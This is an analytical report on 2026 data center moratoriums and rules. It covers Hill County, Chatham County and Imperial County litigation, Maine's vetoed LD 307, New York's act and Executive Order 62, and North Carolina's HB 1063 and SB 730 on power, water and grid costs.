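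The county defended the moratorium on public welfare grounds. The moratorium cited state laws that give counties certain duties. It also let developers apply for waivers. RCM Hill answered that a county's power over roads or subdivisions does not give it the power to freeze a lawful use of private land, and that the waiver process had no clear standards.

The company also claimed that the county had taken its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre, a price that made sense only for a data center, for land that the county's appraisers mostly valued at $7,100. The takings claim was weaker because the US Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a temporary pause is not automatically a taking. That case involved two moratoriums near Lake Tahoe that together lasted about 32 months. Judges must weigh the economic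 harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and count the value that the land will regain when the pause ends. The Court said that pauses of more than a year deserve special skepticism, but Hill County had limited its moratorium to one year.

RCM Hill said that even a short pause could do lasting damage. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was about to study a group of large projects together in a process called Batch Zero. By July 10, the company had to attest that it held every discretionary local approval it needed, or that it needed none. It said it could attest to neither while the moratorium lasted, and that missing the study would delay the project by a year or more. It also had to post a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, or $61.75 million. The company said potential investors had lost interest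 once they heard about the moratorium.

On June 4, residents again urged the commissioners to keep the moratorium, and the commissioners went into a closed session for legal advice, the local newspaper Lakelander (2026) reported. They then voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium to protect taxpayers from liability, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). The moratorium had lasted 23 days, although several accounts incorrectly say two weeks, and the repeal came eight days after the suit.

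RCM Hill had claimed the county could owe it more than $100 million. According to the television station KXXV, by mid-July the company had dropped the case in return for $100,000 in attorney fees, which the county paid from a contingency fund. The repeal came five weeks before the ERCOT deadline, which may explain why the company accepted so little.

The case ended without a court ruling on whether a Texas county can adopt a moratorium. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) took the quick repeal as apparent confirmation that counties lack the power. The county's own attorney had agreed with the developer on the law, which makes it less likely that this small county gave up a good case because it could not afford to lose. The question matters well beyond Hill County because developers plan at least 248 data centers in Texas, nearly half of them in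 unincorporated areas (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county*, 2026). Texas counties, unlike cities, generally cannot use zoning to keep a data center out.

Brassell still called the pause a success. He told Goldenstein (2026) of the Texas Tribune that some "less desirable" projects had left the county and that commissioners had learned of others they had not known about. He was more subdued after the settlement, telling KXXV that the lawsuit "still feels like a loss in many ways" but that it had drawn the state's attention.

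### Chatham County, North Carolina, and vested rights

North Carolina counties have the power to adopt moratoriums, so the dispute in Chatham County was mainly about which projects a moratorium can stop. On February 11, 2026, the county approved a 12-month pause on permits for data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mines in its unincorporated areas. The county's web page *Data Center Moratorium* lists concerns about infrastructure, water, energy, noise and pollution. The county wanted time to study best practices and set standards before permitting any project.

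Eco TIP West, a land development company, sued on April 23. It planned a data center of about 750 MW, partly for cryptocurrency mining, and said it had spent more than $11 million. Eco TIP West LLC's *Complaint* (2026) describes a site in an industrial park that the county rezoned in 2018 to attract large employers. The zoning allowed data processing by right if public water and sewer service was available.

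The most important document in the case is a zoning letter from October 2025. Duke Energy wanted confirmation of the zoning, and Eco TIP's lawyer told the county attorney that the project would lose its place in Duke's queue without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. The planning department issued the letter that day. The next day, after the water provider confirmed that it could serve the site, the planning director added in writing that data processing was a "by right" use on the parcels. Nobody appealed within the 30 days allowed.

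Eco TIP argued that this letter was a development permit under state law and gave it a vested right more than three months before the moratorium. It made several other arguments in case that one failed:

- It had a separate vested right under common law, because it had spent millions in good faith on the strength of county and state approvals.
- North Carolina's "permit choice" law let it continue under the earlier rules.
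- The moratorium statute itself exempted the project.
- The pause amounted to down-zoning, a reduction in what owners may do with their land, and violated the state's limits on it.

The company also challenged the whole moratorium, alleging that officials had met privately with opponents of data centers and then rushed the vote.

According to the complaint, the county refused to recognize an exemption and gave no explanation. But the letter may weaken Eco TIP's main claim. It was titled "Zoning Interpretation" and confirmed what the district allowed without approving a building or site plan. If every such letter created a vested right, a developer could lock in old rules with a one-day request.

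WilmerHale says Eco TIP spent the $11 million in reliance on the zoning permit, but by the company's own account, the spending began in 2022 or earlier. The company could not have relied on the October 2025 letter when it spent money before that month. For that part of its claim, it needed the earlier permits it says it obtained.

By mid-September a state judge had exempted Eco TIP from the pause, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. A zoning letter and $11 million in spending were therefore enough to exempt the project, at least in a trial court. Either one alone might not be enough. A developer with the same letter but little spending would have only the statutory argument, and one with heavy spending but no approvals would have almost nothing to rely on.

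Even with an exemption for one company, Chatham County's moratorium remains in place for others until February 2027. In late October, county leaders joined environmental activists in calling for a statewide moratorium, and organizers said Chatham was the sixth North Carolina county to do so (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*).

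Other counties in the state have responded differently to the same legal risk. Forsyth County's board rejected a moratorium around the end of September after its attorney warned of possible challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Chowan County's commissioners heard similar concerns in November but approved a moratorium 3–2 (Layton, 2026, *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers*). The Chatham ruling poses less risk to a county with no advanced project, because nobody there has a comparable letter or comparable costs.

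### Imperial County, California, and the meaning of an urgent threat

Imperial County approved a data center that would cover nearly a million square feet and be the largest in California, then later tried to stop it. Brennan (2026) described how local leaders came to oppose the project as residents fought back, in *This rural, California county approved a massive new data center*. On June 16, 2026, the supervisors voted unanimously to freeze all data center projects through July (Suzuki, 2026, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*).

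The county said it needed time to study the effects of large data centers. The developer replied that California's emergency procedure requires a current and immediate threat, and that public opposition is not one. At a hearing on July 28, the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm the freeze would prevent.

In September the court struck down the freeze because the county had not provided enough evidence of a current and immediate threat (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). To pause data center projects, a California county has to show that the danger is immediate, but often its main reason for pausing is that it does not yet know how large the danger is. A county would probably do better with specific evidence, such as a finding that the water system could not supply a project close to approval.

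The developer still cannot build. In a separate case that month, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned the county's approval of the project and ordered an environmental review. He found that officials had illegally shielded the project from review under state law (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). That ruling is a much bigger obstacle for the project than a 45-day freeze. It may also make a new emergency moratorium harder to defend, since construction cannot start until the review is complete.

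On October 6 the supervisors voted to reinstate a temporary freeze, and two of them pressed for a special election on data centers (Suzuki, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*). If the new freeze used the same emergency procedure, its first term ended on November 20 and the supervisors had to vote again to keep it. As of December 2026, the first moratorium is void and the project still needs its environmental review, whether or not the second freeze remains in force.

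Developers do not always win these cases. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a challenge to another data center moratorium, partly because the developer had described its property interest inconsistently, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can file again. A company that holds only an option or a purchase contract may find it harder to show what it has lost than one that owns its site, as Eco TIP does.

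### What replaces a moratorium

WilmerHale argues that a moratorium may matter less to developers than the rules a local government adopts during it. That is plausible, since a moratorium delays a project for about a year, while a new noise limit or water rule applies to every later project.

In an early example, Hill County adopted a checklist and a review process for large industrial projects on the day it rescinded its moratorium. Developers must supply information on water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and the policy calls for notice to nearby residents and local media. Brassell said that the checklist draws its authority from various state statutes and has a firmer legal basis than the moratorium. K&L Gates doubted whether the county had authority even for this, but warned clients that such a review can change a project's cost and schedule without formally blocking it. County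 officials had not known about several projects, so the earlier warning is useful to residents, but the policy gives them no way to refuse a project.

DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day moratorium in July 2025 and has extended it several times. Bommarito considers repeated extensions among the riskiest choices a local government can make, because a judge may treat a pause without progress as a ban. North Carolina allows an extension only if the local government has taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" to finish its work, and California requires a written progress report ten days before a moratorium expires.

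It is too early to know how many moratoriums will lead to lasting rules. Bommarito had dates for 213 pauses on data centers, renewable energy and batteries. Local governments adopted 130 of them in 2026, all before the end of April. Pauses typically last a year, so most of those 130 will expire in 2027. In the Triangle, Wendell's pause ends in December 2026, Chatham's in February 2027, and Orange County's and Apex's in April 2027. If these governments copy Loudoun and end by-right approval, developers who arrive after the pauses will need a discretionary vote, which Eco TIP's zoning letter said it did not need.

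## Statewide moratoriums in Maine and New York

A statewide moratorium on data centers forces developers to wait or leave the state, while a county moratorium still lets them look for land in the next county. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. In July, New York's governor imposed one by executive order, leaving unsigned a stricter act the legislature had passed in June.

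Maine's bill would have barred state agencies, towns and counties from issuing permits for data centers. New York's two measures halt only permits from the state's environmental agency, so towns there can still rezone land and approve site plans for data centers that cannot yet get those permits.

States also have stronger legal authority to impose moratoriums than counties such as Hill County, Texas, because a state legislature does not need another government to grant it power. A governor acting alone has less authority than a legislature. She can direct state agencies but usually needs a statute to impose new duties on towns, employers or developers.

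### Maine's bill and the mill in Jay

Maine's LD 307 covered data centers with a load of 20 MW or more. Until November 1, 2027, the bill would have barred towns, state agencies and quasi-independent state bodies from accepting applications for them or issuing any approval to develop, build or operate them. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, which matches descriptions of the bill as passed, contained no exemptions, so a developer that already had some of its permits could not have obtained the rest during the moratorium.

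At least one planned project was just above the bill's size limit. LiquidCool Solutions planned a data center on the former Loring Air Force Base and had an agreement with the local utility for 24 MW, on top of 2 MW already in the building. The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring* reported that the bill could limit the project's scale. The company could probably have gone ahead by reducing the project's power capacity by a little over 6 MW.

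The bill would also have set up a Data Center Coordination Council, chaired by the state's energy commissioner, with 13 other members from state agencies, utilities, towns, and tribal, labor and environmental groups. The council would have studied subjects including electricity rates, grid reliability, water use and developers' nondisclosure agreements, and reported by February 1, 2027. The pause would have ended nine months later, so legislators could have turned the council's advice into law during their 2027 session. The council's budget for outside help was $95,000, a small amount for so many subjects.

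The Maine House passed the moratorium bill 79–62 and the Senate passed it 21–13, according to the Sun Journal. The bill's sponsor said in a statement from the Maine House Democrats that communities across the state had asked for a pause. Senator Mark Lawrence argued that the pause would let Maine "absorb and understand" the effects of data centers, and said that states that already had data centers had felt "tremendous impacts" (Budion, 2026, *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*).

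Governor Janet Mills vetoed the moratorium bill on April 24 because it did not exempt a $550 million data center project in Jay, on the site of the Androscoggin paper mill, which closed in 2023. In her veto message (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" given what large data centers had done to electricity rates and the environment in other states, and wrote that she would have signed the bill with the exemption. The town had worked for two years on the project, which was under contract, had several permits, and had the support of the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce.

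Mills expected the Jay project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. That is as much as $5.5 million of investment per permanent job, so over the long run the property tax may matter more to Jay than the payroll. She also wrote that the project would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which would avoid raising other customers' bills. She based this on the developers' commitments and did not describe an independent check in her message.

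The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, a draft legislators had before them, would have let developers ask the Public Utilities Commission for an exemption. A developer would have needed control of the site before the law took effect, and either a binding connection agreement or written confirmation that the utility had enough capacity without upgrades paid for through rates. The commission would also have had to find that the project would not materially raise ratepayers' costs or harm local water supplies. The Jay project might well have qualified if its developers had the paperwork from the utility. An exemption open to any project far enough along would also have been easier to defend than an exception for one town.

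The legislature passed the bill without either kind of exemption and then failed to override the veto, so Maine has no moratorium. An override takes two-thirds of the vote in each house, and the votes for passage had fallen 15 short of that in the House and two short in the Senate. LegiScan's *ME LD307* lists the bill's last action on April 29. Mills said she would create a study commission by executive order instead. A separate law, LD 713, ended some of the state's data center tax incentives.

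### New York's act and Executive Order 62

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. As of early December, she had neither signed nor vetoed the state's moratorium bill, although some reports say she signed it on July 14.

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the Senate version of New York's Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 1, and both houses passed the bill three days later, 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would bar the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) for one year from issuing any approval to a data center with peak demand of 20 MW or more.

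Hochul's order covers facilities that use or can use 50 MW. A site of that size typically has at least 150,000 square feet, according to Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, an administration staffer called the act complicated and said the order was the fastest way to take action while talks with legislators continued.

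| | Maine's LD 307 | New York's act | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed in April | Passed in June, unsigned | In force since July 14 |
| Size at which the pause applies | 20 MW of load | 20 MW of peak demand | 50 MW, whether used or only usable |
| Approvals on hold | All state and local approvals | All new DEC approvals | Discretionary DEC permits |
| Who escapes | Nobody | Projects under construction when the act takes effect; renewals and changes to existing permits; some public research sites | Projects whose DEC applications were complete before July 14; sites mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care |
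| End of the pause | November 1, 2027 | One year after it takes effect | When the state finishes its environmental review |
| Permanent duties on developers | None | Hearings, renewable power, labor standards, separate utility rates, community funding | None yet |

The exemptions in New York's act and order could produce opposite results for the same project. If a developer has poured the foundations of a 100 MW data center but has not finished its application for one last DEC permit, the act would let the project continue because construction has begun, but the order holds it up because the application is incomplete. If the application is complete but construction has not begun, the order lets the project continue and the act would hold it up.

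DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes both measures as exempting manufacturing, research, education and medical care. That is right for the order but too broad for the act. The bill's text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026), exempts both computing for manufacturing and research facilities that a public research institution controls. It does not exempt hospitals, and a private university's data center would be covered if it were large enough.

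The order is also limited to discretionary permits, for which officials use judgment in deciding whether to approve a project and on what conditions. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) points out that a developer can still obtain ministerial approvals, which staff grant to anyone who meets fixed criteria. These include registrations and coverage under the state's existing general permits for water discharges. A developer who designs a site to need only ministerial approvals could build a data center of any size during the pause. The act would close this gap because it covers every "registration, license, or other form of approval" from the DEC.

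The order lets the DEC require applicants to state in writing whether an application relates to a data center before the agency treats the application as complete, according to Kosek and Lee (2026) in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*. Otherwise, a developer could apply for diesel generators without mentioning the servers they would back up.

The act would keep regulating data centers after its pause ended. A developer of a site of 20 MW or more would have to hold a public hearing in a host community at least three months before receiving any DEC approval. Residents would get 30 days' notice, with details of the site's expected energy and water use and the public incentives sought for it. These larger sites would also have to fund a local program of projects such as heat pumps, solar panels, broadband and drinking water infrastructure.

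Other duties would apply to much smaller data centers. From 2030, those of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources, rising to two-thirds from 2035 and 90% from 2040. Builders of these sites would have to pay prevailing wages, unless a union agreement already covered the work, and use American iron and steel. Sites as small as 1 MW, including existing ones, would have to meet energy efficiency goals that the state would set within a year.

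Hochul's order mostly tells agencies to study and propose rules. It also tells Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, to write a Community Investment Framework to help towns negotiate with developers. The agency's outline suggested a contribution of $1 million per megawatt, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review*. At that rate, the developer of a 180 MW data center would pay $180 million. The framework is guidance, so towns could accept less, but they may well start negotiations from that figure.

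### When New York's pause ends

The order's pause has no fixed end date, although Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) gave its length as up to one year and the law firm Linklaters gave it as one year. The order directs the DEC to hold applications until the Department of Public Service submits a final generic environmental impact statement and the accompanying findings. Unlike an ordinary statement, which covers a single site, a generic one examines the combined effects of a whole class of projects.

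Foley & Lardner found "no fixed deadline" in the order, and Davis Polk told clients that their incomplete applications were on hold "for an indefinite period". Kosek and Lee think the final statement is due within 12 months, but they also conclude that the pause ends with the findings and that one year is only a target. On either reading, the pause continues if the review is late. Davis Polk and Greenberg Traurig, the two firms that list the order's deadlines in most detail, apply the 12 months to a separate DEC report on water withdrawals, which may explain the confusion.

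Hochul expects the process to take about a year, until about July 2027. The department must first hold a hearing and take public comments. It is also working on how to connect large loads to the grid, and a staff proposal is due by February 12, 2027. Greenberg Traurig doubts that the agencies will meet all their timelines, so a developer would be unwise to sign a construction contract that assumes permits in July.

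The act's pause would end after a year, but its environmental report would not be due until 18 months after it became law. The DEC could therefore start approving data centers again six months before the study meant to guide it was due. Assemblymember Anna Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, praised the executive order for lasting until the state completes its review, while noting differences from the act.

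Legislators have kept pressing Hochul to sign. Gonzalez renewed her push for broader rules in November (*Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer*, 2026) and spoke at a rally on December 2. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) described the act that day as still making its way to the governor's desk. A bill can still be pending six months after the vote because in New York the governor's time to decide starts only when the legislature formally delivers it. On its campaign page *Gov Hochul* (2026), the environmental coalition NY Renews congratulates her on her re-election and asks her to sign the act by the end of the year.

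Both houses passed the act with slightly more than the two-thirds they would need to override a veto. That gives legislators some leverage, but their term ends with the year, so a late veto would leave them almost no time to override it. Foley & Lardner expects a compromise could still bring back the 20 MW threshold. If Hochul signed the act as written in December 2026, its pause would run until December 2027 and might last longer than her own pause.

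### How the thresholds treat three sites

Take three proposed data centers, of 15, 40 and 180 MW, none of which has started construction or completed an application.

None of the three measures would pause the 15 MW site, even though at full power it would use as much electricity as about 12,500 homes. In New York, the act would still require the site to buy renewable power and pay prevailing wages.

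The measures differ most in how they treat the 40 MW site. Maine's bill would have stopped it until November 2027. In New York it can proceed today because it falls below the order's 50 MW threshold, but it would lose access to DEC approvals for a year if the act took effect first. The act exempts projects already under construction, so the site's developer has a strong reason to break ground before Hochul decides. Six months of debate may therefore speed up some of the projects the pause is meant to delay.

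All three measures cover the 180 MW site. In Maine, the town could not have accepted the application. In New York, the developer can still seek zoning approval, negotiate with the town and sign a power contract while the DEC permits are on hold. The order might delay a well-funded company by only a few months, since local approvals and grid studies can already take a year or more. A smaller company paying to hold an option on the land may not be able to wait for a review with no end date.

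The 180 MW developer might also try to split the project into smaller pieces, but that would be difficult in New York. The order counts facilities on the same or adjoining sites together, and the act does the same for facilities under common ownership at one site. Maine's bill referred only to "any facility" with a load of 20 MW or more. A developer could have argued that the law did not cover ten separate 18 MW buildings, though a court might have rejected this as an obvious evasion. The unused amendment would have settled the point by adding up the load on adjoining parcels with the same owner.

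Despite the political fight over whether to set the threshold at 20 or 50 MW, the choice probably affects relatively little of New York's planned capacity. The state's queue for large loads held 48 proposals totaling about 12,000 MW at the end of 2025, an average of 250 MW each. Some are probably much smaller, but most of the capacity is likely to be in projects well above both thresholds. The lower threshold matters more to a town facing a 30 MW site next to a school or a small river.

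### The case for a pause, and Trump's demand

That queue is also the main evidence for a statewide pause. In 2022 it held six projects totaling about 1,045 MW, so it grew more than elevenfold in three years. A town reviewing one data center can assess its noise and traffic, but it cannot easily judge how forty others would affect the same grid. The DEC would have the same difficulty if it reviewed each application separately. Kelles made this argument about cumulative effects, which supports a state pause better than a county one. But speculative requests inflate such queues, so New York may be studying a boom several times larger than the one that actually occurs.

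Hochul presented the order as protection for residents, saying in a speech that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The pause prevents the state from approving more sites before it has rules on who pays for the grid. It does not lower anyone's bill by itself, and its value depends on whether the state adopts those rules.

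Opponents of the act object to different parts of it. The Business Council of New York State called its mandates "expansive and unworkable" and predicted serious economic harm. News From The States reported that Ed Nadeau, president of the state's pipe trades association, objected only to losing a year of construction work. His position raises the question of whether the pause is necessary, since New York could adopt hearings, wage standards and separate utility rates without freezing permits. Supporters would answer that a project approved this year may escape next year's rules. That is true of some environmental conditions but less true of electricity rates, which regulators can change for existing customers.

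A state pause can also push projects into neighboring states. Greenberg Traurig warns that the order could "drive investment elsewhere", and Pennsylvania already has projects such as Project Bolt. A data center in Pennsylvania would not use water from upstate New York, but it would produce the same greenhouse gases if it ran on the same fuel. New York would also lose the tax revenue. Grid access may limit how many projects move, since a developer who leaves has to join another queue for a connection.

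The day after Hochul signed the order, President Trump called it a "terrible decision" on Truth Social, described data centers as "LIQUID GOLD", and told New York to reverse course immediately. Hochul answered within hours that New Yorkers deserved more than scraps, according to *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'* (Stan, 2026). Trump's post had no legal effect on the order, which directs a state agency to hold state permits. The pause was still in force in December.

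Trump and Hochul's exchange was partly about price. Trump treated data centers as wealth that the state was turning away. Hochul did not reject them outright, and her administration's suggested price of $1 million per megawatt would make sense only if the state expected to approve some. Many developers should be able to pay that if data centers are as valuable as Trump says, but if they go to Pennsylvania instead, the price was too high.

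### Other states and the 2027 sessions

Other states also attempted moratoriums, but New York and Maine went further. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) tracked efforts in Maryland, Virginia, Georgia, South Dakota and Oklahoma, and had added eight more states by June 8. Georgia's bill would have barred local governments from permitting data centers of any size until December 2028. Maine's approach also restricted local permitting, while New York's did not. The Georgia bill had not advanced beyond introduction.

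Several legislatures can consider statewide moratoriums in early 2027. A pause would change the most in Virginia, which has hundreds of data centers and bars local moratoriums. Only the state could give counties there time to write new rules before the next application. Texas counties are in a similar position after Hill County's retreat. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* lists Texas among the states considering temporary bans or drafting proposals, citing an August 3 moratorium pending a state audit.

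Washington State has less need for a statewide pause because its cities can adopt their own, as Seattle did. Seattle may be close to finishing its study when the state legislature takes up data centers again in 2027, and legislators could copy the city's rules without first stopping construction across the state.

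## Limits on power and water, and who pays for the grid

Some states have tried to set stricter terms for data centers instead of pausing them. Their rules take four main forms. Usage limits cap how much power or water a site may draw, or ban wasteful equipment such as cooling systems that evaporate water. Self-supply rules require developers to build part of a site's power supply. Disclosure rules require companies to report their expected and actual use. Large-load rates set special prices and contract terms for the biggest electricity customers, and are meant to keep other customers from paying the cost of serving them.

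North Carolina considered all four in 2026. Two bills with different approaches stalled in its legislature. The state's Utilities Commission and Duke Energy, the main utility, then settled some of the same questions without a new law.

### HB 1063, clause by clause

Four Democrats in the North Carolina House introduced HB 1063 in late April. The bill, the *Ratepayer and Resource Protection Act* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026), defines a large data center as one with a projected peak demand of at least 40 MW or projected water use of more than a billion liters a year (about 724,000 gallons a day). Most sites use far less water than that, so most of those covered would qualify because of their electricity demand. Facilities under common ownership count as one data center even if they are on separate parcels, so a developer could not avoid the bill by splitting a campus into 18 MW buildings,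 as one might have tried under Maine's bill.

**Disclosure.** Before building a data center of any size, the developer would have to disclose the center's projected peak demand, annual electricity and water use, cooling technology and any on-site clean power. The developer would submit this information, supported by "clear and credible evidence", to the Utilities Commission, the Department of Environmental Quality and the local governments. That would help a town that has to vote on a rezoning with little more than the developer's word. Owners of large data centers would also have to report their actual use every year, and the commission would publish the reports. Only large data centers would have this annual duty, though WFAE's *'North Carolinians want us to get ahead of this.'* (2026) described it as covering every data center in the state.

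The bill would require a certificate from the Utilities Commission to start building or operating a large data center. This is its biggest change, because it would give one state body a veto over the whole project. The applicant would have to show that it would meet the bill's power, water and rate rules, and that other customers would be "held harmless" from any increase in the cost of electric, water or sewer service. Read literally, the last condition is very hard to meet, because even a company that pays for its own substation may push up the price of fuel. The commission could stop most projects by applying this condition strictly, or it could accept an applicant's promise to meet it. The application fee is only $250, so the bill would give the commission $500,000 a year from the state budget for this work.

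**Electricity rates.** Large data centers would pay the utility's full marginal cost, which is the extra cost of serving them, including new power plants and lines. Suppose a utility supplies its existing customers at $50 per megawatt-hour, and a new campus adds 10% to its sales from new plants whose power costs $80. If everyone pays the average, the price rises to about $52.70. At full marginal cost, the campus pays $80 and the others still pay $50. Utilities would have until July 2028 to file such rates, and from January 2029 they could not serve a large data center on any other terms. If the standard rate did not cover the full cost of serving a particular site, the utility would have to negotiate a higher one.

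**Water.** Under the bill, the Department of Environmental Quality would write standards requiring closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water, or reclaimed water "to the maximum extent practicable". The standards could not allow evaporation as the main way to remove heat. The bill sets no cap in gallons. Cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity, and if it added 10 MW to a site's peak, the developer would have to provide another 2.5 MW of clean generation under the bill's self-supply rule.

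The bill's remaining clauses would end tax breaks and other incentives for data centers, which are part of a separate dispute in the state. They would also tie some of Duke's earnings to affordability and efficiency. The bill preserves local zoning powers, so Chatham County could still have adopted its moratorium under it.

### What a quarter of peak demand means

HB 1063's most unusual clause would require a large data center to install enough on-site clean generation "to offset at least twenty-five percent (25%)" of its projected peak demand. WFAE reported this as a requirement to generate a quarter of the site's power, which is very different.

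Peak demand is the highest rate at which a site draws electricity. For a 300 MW campus, 25% of the peak is 75 MW of generating capacity. Because of night and clouds, solar panels in a sunny location might average about 25% of their maximum output over a year, so 75 MW of panels would generate about 164,000 megawatt-hours. A campus running at 80% of its peak would use about 2.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so the panels would supply about 8% of its electricity. Supplying a quarter would take 240 MW of panels.

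A 75 MW nuclear plant running 90% of the time would satisfy the same clause and supply about 28% of the campus's electricity. The bill takes its definition of clean energy from the North Carolina General Assembly's *Clean Energy and Energy Efficiency Portfolio Standard (CEPS)*, which includes nuclear, fusion, solar, wind, hydropower, landfill gas and animal waste. Natural gas does not qualify, and neither does a battery by itself, because it only stores power. The generation must be running on the day the data center opens, and no developer could finish a reactor in time for a campus due in 2029. Most developers would probably choose solar.

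At five to ten acres per megawatt, a typical range for large solar farms, 75 MW would take 375 to 750 acres, possibly more than the data center itself. The bill defines "on-site" generation as generation "directly interconnected with" the data center, so even panels on a neighboring farm would seem to count if they had their own line to the campus. Credits and contracts for power generated elsewhere would not count, since buying credits from a solar farm in another state does nothing to relieve the lines around a company's own campus.

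The panels produce nothing before sunrise on a winter morning, so Duke must be ready to supply all 300 MW. The clause would reduce the fuel Duke burns and significantly ease the load on the grid on sunny summer afternoons, but Duke might still need as many power plants as before.

The Utilities Commission could fix part of this. The bill requires it to write rules for verifying capacity, and the word "offset" is somewhat open to interpretation. If the commission credited panels at only a quarter of their rated output, the campus would need 300 MW of them. The plainer reading is that installed capacity counts in full, because another subsection compares that capacity with projected peak demand. The commission could also raise the 25% minimum, or waive it where compliance is "technologically infeasible" and the developer pays for an equivalent way to help the grid. High cost alone does not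 appear to justify a waiver.

### SB 730 and the coal plants

House Republicans offered milder rules in SB 730. Representative Matthew Winslow, who co-wrote the bill, said it would make data centers "pay their fair share", according to WFAE's *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant* (2026). The version the House passed on June 3, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), applies to data centers of 100 MW or more, so a 60 MW site would face HB 1063's rules but not SB 730's.

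| | HB 1063 | SB 730, as the House passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 40 MW of peak demand, or a billion liters of water a year | 100 MW of peak monthly demand |
| State certificate | Required before construction or operation | None |
| Self-supply | Clean capacity equal to 25% of projected peak | None, but a study due by May 2027 would consider it |
| Cooling | No evaporative systems; closed-loop or reclaimed water as far as practicable | No evaporative systems; the state may require closed-loop or reclaimed water where supplies are a concern |
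| Grid costs | Full marginal cost, under rates the commission approves | A contract with minimum bills, credit requirements and exit terms |
| Public information | Forecasts before construction for all sites, annual reports for large ones | Contracts filed with the commission, though companies may mark them confidential |
| Noise | No rule | A study of the effect on homes and schools within 500 feet |

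SB 730 would require each large data center to have a contract that prevents subsidies from other retail customers "to the maximum extent reasonably feasible". This protection is weaker than some news coverage suggested. Bae (2026), in *NC bill would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades*, described the bill as requiring developers to pay for grid expansions, transmission upgrades and new power generation. The bill leaves the utility and the developer to negotiate terms designed to cover these costs. WHQR's *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill* (2026) also reported a minimum contract of 15 years. The UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 730* (2026) shows that a committee had removed that minimum the day before the vote. The final version requires only a term long enough for the utility to recover its extra costs.

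The industry won a change on water too. An earlier version of the bill required closed-loop cooling. After a lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, raised concerns, the sponsors let the state decide where to require it as necessary, WHQR reported. Another part of the bill still makes developers attest to a closed-loop or liquid cooling system before they can get local approval. The state's water rules would exempt any site that already held a local approval or a state permit when they took effect, so those rules would not stop a developer with either one from keeping evaporative cooling.

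Most of the House debate was about a clause on Duke's power plants that does not mention data centers. Under it, the Utilities Commission could not let Duke retire baseload plants, or other plants above 100 MW that can run on demand, until it had approved construction of a nuclear plant of at least 1,000 MW. Duke plans to close its eight remaining coal units in North Carolina between 2031 and 2040. Inside Climate News wrote in *A New N.C. Ratepayer Bill Puts the Brakes on Data Centers* that the bill "conjoins two opposing ideas": restraint on data centers and freedom for Duke to burn fossil fuels.

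Democrats argued that customers would have to pay for old, expensive plants in the meantime. Duke's planning documents partly support them, since the company expects coal prices to stay volatile and coal to become less competitive. Republicans set aside Representative Brandon Lofton's amendment to repay customers for the extra cost and defeated a motion to split the bill, which would have let Democrats vote for the data center rules alone. Drew Ball of the environmental group NRDC called those rules "a good first step" in the group's *North Carolina Data Center Reforms Tied to More Fossil Fuels*, but said the bill limited new energy development to coal and nuclear power. That overstates the limits, because the bill restricts which plants Duke may close but leaves it free to build solar farms.

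Representative Dean Arp, the bill's other author, pointed to Winter Storm Elliott, when Duke cut power to about half a million North Carolina customers on Christmas Eve. He wanted no reliable plant to close before its replacement was ready. The bill would not ensure this, because it would allow closures once the commission approved a reactor, years before the reactor produced power. Duke estimates that its fastest nuclear project would take 10 to 13 years and that it would apply for state approval in the first year. If Duke applied in 2027 and won approval by 2030, the clause might not delay any coal closures. If Duke never applied, or the commission refused, the coal plants could not close at all. The critics' complaint is serious, but how much coal the bill would add depends mostly on when Duke commits to a reactor.

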